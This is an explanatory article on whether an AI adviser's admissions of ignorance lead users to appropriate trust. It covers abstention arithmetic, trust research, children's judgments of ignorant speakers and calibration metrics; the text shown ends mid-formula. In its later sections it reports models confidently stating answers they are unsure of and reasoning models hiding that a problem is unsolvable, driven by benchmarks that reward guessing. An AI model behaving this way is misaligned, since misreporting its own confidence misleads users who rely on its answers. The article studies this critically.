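# Does an AI adviser's admission of ignorance lead people to trust it where it deserves trust?

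## Trust, reliance and the ways an AI system says it does not know

An AI adviser is a program that people consult for information or recommendations. Today it is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. These programs can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Developers therefore design some of them to add words of doubt to certain answers, leave certain questions unanswered, or always display a warning about errors. Researchers in psychology and computer science study how these admissions of ignorance affect users.

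Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot ten health questions. It answers eight of them plainly, including whether he can take ibuprofen with his tablets and how long flu stays contagious. It replies "I don't know" to the other two, about a herbal remedy and a rare side effect. The eight answers may deserve more trust than if the chatbot had answered all ten, depending on how often it says "I don't know" to questions it would have got wrong. Whether the man actually trusts them more is a matter of psychology. He might admire the honesty and take the ibuprofen without checking, or he might decide that a chatbot that can't answer a question about a herbal remedy is not much use for anything.

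The eight plain answers are unflagged answers, meaning they carry no expression of doubt but come from a system that does express doubt about others. Coverage, the share of questions the adviser answers, is 80% here. If seven of the eight are right, selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions the adviser chose to answer, is about 88%. The man needs to know the selective accuracy, but he can work out only the coverage.

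### Trust that fits the adviser

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that work on AI still cites for its definitions, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust in an adviser is the belief that it will be right or helpful, while reliance is acting on its advice. People often do one without the other. The man may doubt the answer about ibuprofen but follow it anyway because the pharmacy has closed. Lee and See give the reverse case of operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

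People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Overreliance on advice means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

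Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the adviser is, answer by answer. Lee and See describe several ways this match can fail. Trust is poorly calibrated when its overall level is too high or too low, as when the man believes nearly everything from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. It has poor resolution when large differences in reliability produce only small differences in trust. It lacks specificity when it is based on the whole system rather than the part in use (the chatbot may be good on common drugs and bad on herbal remedies), or on the system's long-run average rather than its reliability at the moment. An "I don't know" mainly affects resolution and specificity, because the man may already have a fair opinion of the chatbot overall and still not know which of its answers are bad.

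People can learn when to trust a program without the program becoming more accurate. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model does better on some cases than on others, as a credit-scoring model might for certain groups of applicants, a loan officer can trust it on those applicants even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means knowing the patterns that separate its right cases from its wrong ones. An AI system that says "I don't know" on the cases it would probably get wrong gives people such a pattern.

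Jacovi and colleagues require more than a match between trust and reliability, though. They count trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If an attractive interface led someone to trust a chatbot that happened to be excellent, the trust would match the chatbot's reliability only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction between warranted trust, which will mostly be appropriate, and appropriate trust, which need not be warranted. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring it, making the model better or worse, then measuring it again. If trust doesn't change, the model's quality didn't produce it. For most purposes, a match between trust and reliability is enough. The causal test is useful for studying admissions of ignorance because the words "I don't know"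 might win trust by their tone, regardless of which questions prompt them.

### Hedges, percentages, silence and small print

A hedge is an answer that includes words of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". Numerical confidence expresses the doubt as a figure, such as 85%. Figures are easier to check than words, because one can count how often the answers marked 85% are right. An adviser has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Lee and See use "calibration" to describe the listener's trust; here it describes the adviser.) A chatbot that marks every answer 80% and is right on 80% of them has perfect calibration, but a user still cannot tell which answers to doubt. For that, the signal needs discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. People can have discrimination too, if they follow good advice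 and reject bad advice.

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer and says so, as in "I don't know" or "the model defers to you". *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rule a system uses to decide which questions to skip from what users see, which is a system that sometimes gives no answer and some explanation of why. Users interpret each abstention in light of that explanation, so the same abstention could seem prudent with one wording and like a failure with another.

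A general disclaimer is a standing warning that the system can be wrong, such as the small print under a chat window. Its usefulness is limited because it isn't tied to any particular answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, argue that people need cues that vary from case to case, since someone who sees the same kind of output every time has no basis for deciding when to follow the advice and when to override it. A disclaimer might lower an inflated opinion of the chatbot, but the man can't use it to decide whether to worry about the ibuprofen or the flu.

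Some replies look like admissions of ignorance but are not. If the man asks how many of his tablets would kill him, the chatbot may decline to answer even though it could produce the figure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Both involve a shared commitment to refuse, and features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the final layers of the network, with signals about knowledge in one case and about norms in the other. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another reason for not answering, which is that the question is too unclear to have an answer. A refusal for safety is hardly evidence about what the chatbot knows, so it gives the man no reason to trust its other answers more or less.

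Studies do not always separate refusals due to ignorance from refusals made for other reasons. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot replies together with the message each user sent next. They coded uncertainty cues, disclaimers and refusals as separate features, but counted any declined request as a refusal, whatever the reason. The odds that a user would dispute the reply rather than go along with it were about twice as high when it contained a refusal (an odds ratio of 2.09) and barely higher when it contained an expression of uncertainty (1.04). These are correlations, and awkward questions may well produce both refusals and arguments. Still, a study that pooled the two features would not describe either accurately. Wolczynski and colleagues note that earlier research on safety refusals mostly found that they annoyed users, which is a poor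 guide to how people react to an honest "I don't know".

### How studies measure the effect

The easiest way to measure trust or reliance is to ask participants to rate how far they trust the system or would rely on it. Such ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

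Another possible measure of reliance is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but people may have held those answers before they saw the advice. If the man already knew about ibuprofen and blood pressure, the chatbot did not cause his agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore warns against inferring any reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice.

The judge-adviser design gets round this by collecting the first answer. Psychologists devised it to study advice between people. One person, the judge, makes an initial judgment, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. In the AI version the program takes the adviser's part. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their initial answer to the AI's. For numerical questions they use the weight of advice:

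weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the man guesses that flu stays contagious for four days, the chatbot says eight, and he settles on six, the weight he gave the advice is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), or one half. A weight of zero means he ignored the advice, and a weight of one means he adopted it fully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered both before and after the advice.

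Switching still doesn't show whether the advice was good. To find that out, a study has to measure overreliance and underreliance separately, and many measure only one. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people at first follow 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The developers then add expressions of doubt, and people become warier and follow only 60% of each.

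| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 answers) | Well-placed reliance: 64 before, 48 after | Underreliance: 16 before, 32 after |
| Advice is wrong (20 answers) | Overreliance: 16 before, 12 after | Well-placed rejection: 4 before, 8 after |

Average reliance has fallen from 80 answers to 60, and overreliance from 16 to 12, but underreliance has doubled, and people separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as badly as before. A paper that reported only the first two figures could make the change look like a success. Average reliance would also have fallen to 60 if people had stopped following all 16 wrong answers and just four of the right ones, but then every answer they followed would have been correct.

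The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the same problem, this time with an increase in reliance. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When they could see that the assessments conflicted, their decisions did not change. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 75% in both situations, so agreement did not make an answer more likely to be correct.

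Comparisons between studies need care because researchers count overreliance differently. If someone already holds a wrong belief and a chatbot confirms it, the case counts as overreliance under one convention but is excluded under another because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each convention. Another concern is that 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks with little at stake for them. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, a person who perceives no risk is not showing trust.

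These measures are even harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the judge-adviser design assumes a clear moment of decision, while chatbot users go back and forth and adopt parts of answers. A man who accepts half of a chatbot's answer, asks two more questions and then rings a pharmacist does not fit easily into any cell of the table.

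### Sorting or a blanket effect

There are two rival accounts of how people respond when an AI adviser admits ignorance. In the first, they rely less on the answer it flags as uncertain and rely on its other answers as much as those answers deserve. In the second, they judge the adviser as a whole, trusting everything it says more because it seems honest or less because it seems not very good.

Automation researchers studied a version of this choice long before chatbots. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single opinion (system-wide trust) rather than judge each on its own record (component-specific trust). Lopez and colleagues (2022),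 in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, ask whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses faith in the cruise control alone or also in the car's other automatic functions. A study of 36 people monitoring two gauges is weak evidence about chatbots. Its participants also had to work out from experience which aid was less reliable, whereas a chatbot that says "I don't know" tells people where it is weak, which ought to make it easier for them to decide when to trust it.

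The two accounts are hard to tell apart. If people follow unflagged answers more once the chatbot starts to abstain, they might be trusting all its answers more because it seems honest. But if the abstentions remove likely errors, the remaining answers are more accurate on average, and a sensible listener would also follow them more, including the wrong ones, which look no different from the rest. A variant of Jacovi and colleagues' test could separate the two accounts. The chatbot would abstain on questions chosen at random, so that its abstentions carry no information about the other answers, and researchers would check whether trust in those answers still rises.

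In an experiment on personal finance, Wolczynski and colleagues made their AI abstain at random and kept the quality of its advice the same with and without abstention. The abstentions raised acceptance of the remaining advice among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance and tended to lower it among people who did not. Participants knew that the system advised selectively, so those who trusted it more were not being unreasonable. But the result makes it harder to choose between the two accounts, because a general shift in trust can run in opposite directions in different people, and an average close to zero may hide both.

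## What an admission of ignorance should tell a listener

When an adviser starts saying "I don't know" to some questions, its other answers may deserve more trust, less trust or the same trust as before. Simple arithmetic shows which, and provides a benchmark for how much people's trust should change.

### How much trust the other answers earn

Let a be the share of all questions the adviser would get right if it answered every one, and c its coverage. Let w be its would-be accuracy on the questions it withholds, meaning the share of them it would have got right if it had answered. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of selective accuracy, s, and would-be accuracy:

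a = c × s + (1 − c) × w

Rearranging gives selective accuracy:

s = (a − (1 − c) × w) / c

Subtracting a from both sides gives the rise in trust that the abstentions earn:

s − a = ((1 − c) / c) × (a − w)

Whether trust in an adviser's answers should go up or down depends only on how accurate it would be on the questions it withholds, compared with its accuracy on all questions. If it would do worse on the withheld questions, the answers it does give are more accurate than its average. If it would do equally well on both, its abstentions are no reason to trust its answers more, however often it abstains.

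Suppose a health chatbot is asked 100 questions, would get 80 right if it answered them all, and declines to answer 20. Its coverage c, the share of questions it answers, is 80%, so (1 − c) / c is one quarter.

| The 20 withheld questions | Would-be accuracy | Right answers among the other 80 | Selective accuracy | Earned change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 would have been wrong | 40% | 72 | 90% | up 10 points |
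| Chosen at random, so about 4 would have been wrong | 80% | 64 | 80% | none |
| None would have been wrong | 100% | 60 | 75% | down 5 points |

Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment belongs in the middle row because its abstentions were random. A developer could easily produce the perverse-looking bottom row by making a chatbot decline every question about doses, a subject on which it is reliable, while letting it answer questions about herbal remedies, on which it is not.

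Abstentions therefore sometimes justify more trust in the remaining answers, and only an increase beyond that is unwarranted. If a user's trust rises from 80% to 95%, the abstentions justify 10 of those 15 points in the top row and none in the middle row. In the top row, a user whose trust rises only to 85% is underrating the chatbot.

All this assumes the user started with an accurate opinion of the chatbot. In the top row, someone who thought it was right 95% of the time should lower that estimate to 90%, and so trust it less after the admissions even though its answers have improved.

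Selective accuracy is also an average. Imagine 80 of the questions concern common drugs, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and 20 concern herbal remedies, where it is right 40% of the time. If it abstains on the herbal remedies, a user who expected 80% accuracy on everything should now expect 90% on the questions it answers. A user who already knew that it was more accurate on drugs than on herbal remedies should not change their opinion of the drug answers.

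A single "I don't know" is harder to interpret. Declining to answer one question in a hundred can raise selective accuracy from 80% to at most 80.8%. But a user who had assumed that the chatbot always answers learns from one abstention that it sometimes doesn't, and that could justify a bigger change of mind. The size of the change depends on which questions the user thinks the chatbot declines to answer, which amounts to a guess about w.

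### Why anyone should believe an "I don't know"

When a chatbot says it doesn't know, users can't see the answer it would have given, so they need some other reason to think that it withholds its bad answers rather than its good ones. With human experts, one reason is that admitting ignorance is embarrassing, so they are unlikely to do it when they know the answer.

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models this formally. An expert is either competent or incompetent, and a question is either answerable or unanswerable. For example, nobody can reliably call a very close election in advance. A competent expert finds the answer if there is one and otherwise recognises that there isn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing in either case. A decision-maker hears the expert, acts on what they say, and then judges their competence. In the simplest version, the expert cares only about that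 judgement.

Suppose 60 such experts, half of them competent, each face a yes-or-no question. A third of the questions are answerable, and for anyone who doesn't know the answer, yes and no are equally likely. Ten competent experts know the answer, while the other 20 competent experts and all 30 incompetent ones do not. If everybody is honest, those 50 say "I don't know", and a listener who hears this should lower their estimate of the chance that the speaker is competent from 50% to 40% (20 in 50). A listener who hears an answer should raise that estimate to 100%.

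Experts who admit ignorance lose some standing, but their honesty makes the remaining answers much more useful. All ten experts who answer are right. If the other 50 had guessed, 25 would have been right by luck, and overall accuracy would have been 35 in 60, or 58%. With that figure, coverage of one sixth and would-be accuracy of one half, the formula gives a selective accuracy of 100%.

Admitting ignorance lowers an expert's standing, which tempts experts to bluff. In this model, checking their answers later never stops those who care only about their reputation. An expert who guesses correctly passes for competent, while one who guesses wrong reveals only that they didn't know, as an admission would have, and has a standing of 40% either way. Guessing therefore gives an average standing of 70%, against 40% for honesty.

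This result depends on Backus and Little's contestable assumption that a decision-maker won't treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. They reason that competent experts who lack an answer have the same incentive to guess as incompetent ones. If listeners did treat wrong guesses as proof of incompetence, experts might do better to admit ignorance.

They propose that the decision-maker later find out whether the question was answerable, as well as what the answer was. A competent expert with an unanswerable question can then say "I don't know" and keep a standing of 50%, whereas answering would expose them as a fraud. If two-thirds of questions are unanswerable, an incompetent expert who says "I don't know" keeps 50% in those cases and drops to zero in the rest, for an average of 33%. Guessing succeeds only if the question was answerable and the guess was lucky, which happens one time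 in six, for an average of 17%. Both kinds of expert therefore do better to admit ignorance. But if two-thirds of questions were answerable, the incompetent expert would go back to guessing.

Even then, an admission doesn't show why the expert has no answer. Incompetent experts would never say "I don't know because I'm incompetent" if they could say "I don't know because nobody can", so hearing the second excuse is not by itself evidence of competence.

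An adviser who answers many questions can also cheat by claiming ignorance where doing so does it little harm, to gain trust in its other answers. A model with only one question can't capture this. A company can set how often its chatbot abstains, and it doesn't have to pick the questions the chatbot would get wrong. A machine's "I don't know" is therefore only as informative as the rule for when it abstains, however much a human expert would have lost by saying the same thing.

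### Credit for not knowing the unknowable

Sometimes listeners can judge for themselves whether a question can be answered. *The better part of not knowing* (Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, 2015) tested whether people give credit for "virtuous ignorance", or admitting that one doesn't know something nobody could know. Children from kindergarten to sixth grade and 53 adults saw 16 questions, each with replies from two self-described experts. Half the questions had a findable answer, such as the number of keys on a piano, and half didn't, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. One expert always gave an exact number, while the other always replied, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants chose which expert they thought was better.

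Adults chose the expert who admitted not knowing on 90% of the unanswerable questions. Children in fourth to sixth grade did so 74% of the time, those in second and third grade 47%, and kindergarteners only 28%. On the answerable questions, every age group preferred the expert who gave a number. Adults therefore favored an admission of ignorance only when the question was unanswerable.

A second experiment looked at why young children fail. The five- and six-year-olds rated the unanswerable questions as harder to find out about than the answerable ones, but they still picked the expert who admitted ignorance only 24% of the time, compared with 83% for adults. Younger children seem to notice that a question is too hard but believe a confident answer to it anyway.

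Adults might do the same on less obvious questions. Kominsky and colleagues point out that someone who has never heard of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle could easily prefer a physicist who claims to know a particle's exact position and velocity. People often rely on the experts they are judging to learn which questions can be answered, and a patient who hears a doctor say "I don't know" may be in that position. The experts in the experiment also gave a reason for their ignorance, and Kominsky and colleagues doubt that "I don't know" alone would ever make someone look like an expert.

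People apply similar standards to machines. Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (2025), repeated the test with pairs of smart speakers. They tested 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents. From about age eight, children mostly preferred the speaker that admitted ignorance about the future, such as which boys' name would be most popular in three years. For things impossible to count, such as blades of grass, they did so consistently only from about age ten, perhaps because they think computers are very good at counting. On answerable questions, children chose the speaker that said "I don't know" less than a quarter of the time.

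Children who were familiar with smart speakers were more likely to accept exact answers to unanswerable questions, especially at older ages. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that these children may have used the devices as calculators and homework aids and so come to expect an answer to everything.

These results fit selective trust, since participants gave the same words more or less credit depending on the question. But participants compared two replies to one question at a time, and the later study used new smart speakers on every trial, so neither experiment could show whether an adviser who sensibly admitted ignorance about leaves would then gain more trust about pianos.

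Research on forecasts also distinguishes between doubting oneself and describing an uncertain world. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports match, made their own forecast, and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another.

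Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants chose directly between two advisers, most leaned towards the one who included uncertainty in the advice, except that they disliked a confident-sounding adviser who added "probably". In later work on numerical estimates, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser's came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

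A plausible explanation is that people take "I'm not sure" to describe the adviser and "a 70% chance" to describe the match. Everyone knows that sports results are uncertain, so an adviser who gives odds seems to understand the question. If so, people are roughly applying the check that Backus and Little recommend. This reaction may not carry over to a question like whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, where a listener expects a definite answer to exist and could take any doubt as a sign that the adviser hasn't learned it. The studies also measured reactions to the uncertain advice itself, so they provide little evidence about whether a person who likes a 70% forecast will believe the same adviser's next unhedged claim.

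### Ignorance that stays in one subject

Developmental psychologists have come closer to testing that kind of spillover. In a 2017 experiment, Tamar Kushnir and Melissa Koenig showed some three- and four-year-olds an adult who said she didn't know the names of familiar objects, and showed others an adult who named the same objects wrongly. Afterwards the children were willing to learn new things from the ignorant adult but not from the inaccurate one. Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh (2022) write in *Trust comes when you admit what you don’t know* that after the inaccurate adult called a ball "a shoe", children wouldn't believe her about the location of a hidden toy, even when they knew she could help them find it.

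That article's title overstates the experiment's result. The experiment compared an adult who admitted ignorance with one who got everything wrong, so it shows that admitting ignorance damages trust less than confident error does, not that it wins trust. The children also had nobody else to learn from, and might have listened to the ignorant adult for that reason alone.

In *Preschoolers’ Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019) had 41 preschoolers choose which of two adults to ask, and which to believe, about unfamiliar objects. One adult had said she didn't know what a ball, a cup and a shoe were called. The other had looked at her phone and exchanged greetings, revealing nothing about what she knew. For the objects' names, the children picked the ignorant adult about 32% of the time. For what the objects were used for, they picked her about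 half the time, which was no different from chance.

The experimenters also let the children share out stickers, a common measure of how much a child likes someone. The ignorant adult got an average of 2.5 out of every five, so the children showed no sign of admiring her honesty or dismissing her. They held her ignorance of names against her mainly on questions about names, a clear example of selective trust.

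The 32% figure probably overstates how much children avoided the ignorant adult, because it counts children who couldn't decide whom to ask as not having chosen her. An adult who doesn't know the word "ball" is also an unusual case. Her admission gives a child good reason to think poorly of her vocabulary, but little reason to think she is carefully screening out mistakes.

An adviser can also be too careful to be useful. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), one character made only statements that were true by definition and therefore uninformative, while another made informative statements that children couldn't check. By age five, children consistently preferred to learn from the informative character, although only the other one had a perfect record. This preference is sensible because anyone can avoid errors by making empty statements, and doing so is no evidence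 that they know the names of unfamiliar objects. People might react the same way to a chatbot that answers very few questions, however accurate those answers are.

### When confidence proves misplaced

The adult who called a ball a shoe lost more trust than the adult who admitted ignorance, and studies show that adults judge witnesses in a similar way. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that people who read testimony believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one when neither had made a mistake. An error did more damage to a witness who had been sure of it, and could leave that witness less credible than one who had made the same error with some doubt. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge a witness's calibration, meaning whether the witness is confident at the right times.

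The arithmetic supports this reaction. In the top row of the earlier table, 60% of the answers the chatbot withheld would have been wrong. If it had given them with a hedge, a mistake among them would be no surprise and no reason to doubt the rest. Only 10% of its unflagged answers are wrong, so a mistake there is a reason to trust all of them a little less. People who react as Tenney's participants did change their opinion of the whole witness, but they base the change on relevant evidence. A general gain in credibility can therefore be partly deserved if the speaker's doubts have turned out to be about the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

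Judging calibration takes some mental effort. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues describe a later study by Tenney and colleagues in which both adults and five- and six-year-olds at first believed a confident speaker over a cautious one. When they learned that the confident speaker had been wrong before, only the adults switched to the cautious speaker. Kominsky and colleagues note that adults with a heavy load on their attention behaved like the children. A busy or distracted user might therefore go by confidence alone, even after a confident answer has proved wrong.

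Other experiments found this change in children at a somewhat younger age. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one when they had no other information. When the hesitant speaker had the better record of accuracy, children were more likely to prefer that speaker the older they were. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (2020), children of about five considered whether a speaker's earlier confidence had been justified.

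That last experiment and Kominsky and colleagues' test of virtuous ignorance share a weakness. Participants had to choose between an overconfident speaker and a suitably hesitant one, so we can't tell whether they were rewarding hesitation or punishing overconfidence. If people mainly punish overconfidence, a chatbot that admits ignorance will look good next to one that has just made an embarrassing mistake, but will gain little from the admission when people have no other chatbot to compare it with.

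Hesitation by itself seems to make a speaker less believable. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (2025), a review of how people judge other people's memories, reports that mock jurors find less confident witnesses less believable, though the effect appears modest. The jurors' reaction may be reasonable, since the review also notes that under good conditions, an eyewitness's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether they have identified the right person.

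### Admitting a small flaw to sell the rest

The findings that best fit a general gain in credibility come from situations where the admission reveals little or nothing about the speaker's other claims. DailyGood describes one such finding, from work by Bowes and colleagues on children's views of intellectual humility. In their first experiment, children over five and a half preferred humble, uncertain adults to arrogant, certain ones. But the objects and words were ambiguous, so the humble adult was also more accurate. When the team repeated the experiment with 118 other children, using nonsense objects and words, the preference was weaker but did not disappear. Some of it may therefore have been a liking for humility itself, or a dislike of arrogance, which the experiment paired with certainty.

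Advertising is a closer parallel to an AI adviser with a product to sell. A two-sided message includes something unfavourable to its sender. An advertisement for walking boots might concede that they come in only two colours and then say that they are waterproof. Shoppers may reason that a company willing to admit a drawback is probably telling the truth about the rest. In experiments, advertisements that concede a drawback without arguing it away come across as more credible than purely favourable ones.

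By the benchmark, this gain is mostly unearned. If the company disclosed every flaw in its boots, its silence about leaks would be good evidence that they don't leak. But the company chooses what to disclose, and admitting to a shortage of colours does it little harm. The number of colours also has nothing to do with whether the boots let in water. Similarly, a chatbot that readily admits it doesn't know about an obscure herbal remedy gives a user very little reason to trust it about ibuprofen.

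Finding a source more credible doesn't always lead people to rely on it more. The advertisements that gained credibility by conceding a flaw were not reliably more persuasive. Outside advertising, messages that raised an opposing argument and rebutted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an opposing argument without rebutting it were no more credible than one-sided messages and were less persuasive.

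Expectations probably explain part of the difference. People expect advertisements to boast, so an admitted flaw surprises them, and it may appeal most to those who distrust advertising. Some consumer research suggests that conceding a flaw can win over sceptical readers without putting off less sceptical ones. Similarly, an "I don't know" might impress a user who expects chatbots to bluff but go almost unnoticed by one who already assumes that a good adviser admits its limits.

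## How well AI systems' admissions of ignorance track their errors

A chatbot's "I don't know" is a reason to trust its other answers more only if it would probably have got that question wrong. In 2025, most leading models guessed when they didn't know the answer. As of late 2026, some decline most of the questions they would probably get wrong, while others still answer nearly everything.

### Where an expressed doubt comes from

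A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 and "no" 0.03. The 0.97 is a measure of confidence, but the user doesn't see it unless the developer displays it.

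Token probabilities can be quite accurate after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could predict better just by rescaling them, so pretraining tends to correct them. They reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. That later stage adjusts a model by rewarding some replies over others, and it does not penalise inaccurate probabilities as pretraining does.

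These probabilities also describe words rather than claims, so "a week" and "seven days" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. Researchers can get round this by asking a question several times and comparing the replies. Kalai and colleagues asked the AI model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked confident by itself, but anyone who saw all three would doubt them.

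A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. It generates its answer as text, so the stated figure may not match its token probabilities. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two measures in a puzzle game. A person who could see a target pattern told an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place, and the AI had to work out which one the person meant. Its token probabilities showed an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. When the researchers separately asked it to divide probability among the candidate pieces, its answers were much closer to its accuracy.

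Users mostly see neither number, only whether the reply contains words of doubt, and that depends on what the model's training has rewarded. In the puzzle, stated uncertainty rose as instructions became vaguer, but GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5, which asked most often, on 16.7%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal workings distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet they often don't tell the user that a problem has no solution. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

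Training models to hedge better could close that gap, but only where the model has some internal sign of doubt to express, and sometimes it has none. When the puzzle included other pieces that fitted the description, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty barely changed.

### Calibration error and AUROC

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from how often the answers are right. To calculate the usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero. In the puzzle, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.44, which is the gap between 97% and 53%, and the stated beliefs had one of 0.15.

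AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two health chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

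| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 82% | 50 | 41 |
| | 78% | 50 | 39 |
| Chatbot B | 60% | 80 | 80 |
| | 50% | 20 | 0 |

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because it gets 41 of 50 answers right at 82% confidence and 39 of 50 right at 78%. But its confidence barely discriminates between right and wrong answers. Pairing each of its 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 451 pairs and the two are tied in 798. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (451 + 399) / 1,600, or 0.53. Withholding the 50 less confident answers would halve coverage and raise selective accuracy only from 80% to 82%.

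Chatbot B is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.42, but its AUROC is 1. If it withheld every answer marked 50%, the remaining 80 answers would all be right. Its developers could also fix its calibration by relabelling 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%. No relabelling would help users find chatbot A's mistakes.

Discrimination matters more for deciding when to abstain. The stated beliefs in the puzzle had an AUROC of 0.65, meaning that a right placement got a higher stated belief than a wrong one in about two-thirds of pairs. That is better than chance, but an abstention rule based on these beliefs would withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through. The newest model in that test was GPT-5.5, and later models may do better.

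### Why models guess

Some errors, such as wrong birthdays, are hard to avoid in pretraining because the text contains no pattern from which to work out the fact. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

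Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining, even when the guess is a random birthday with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that admits every gap in its knowledge will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer containing false claims.

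They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the test instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

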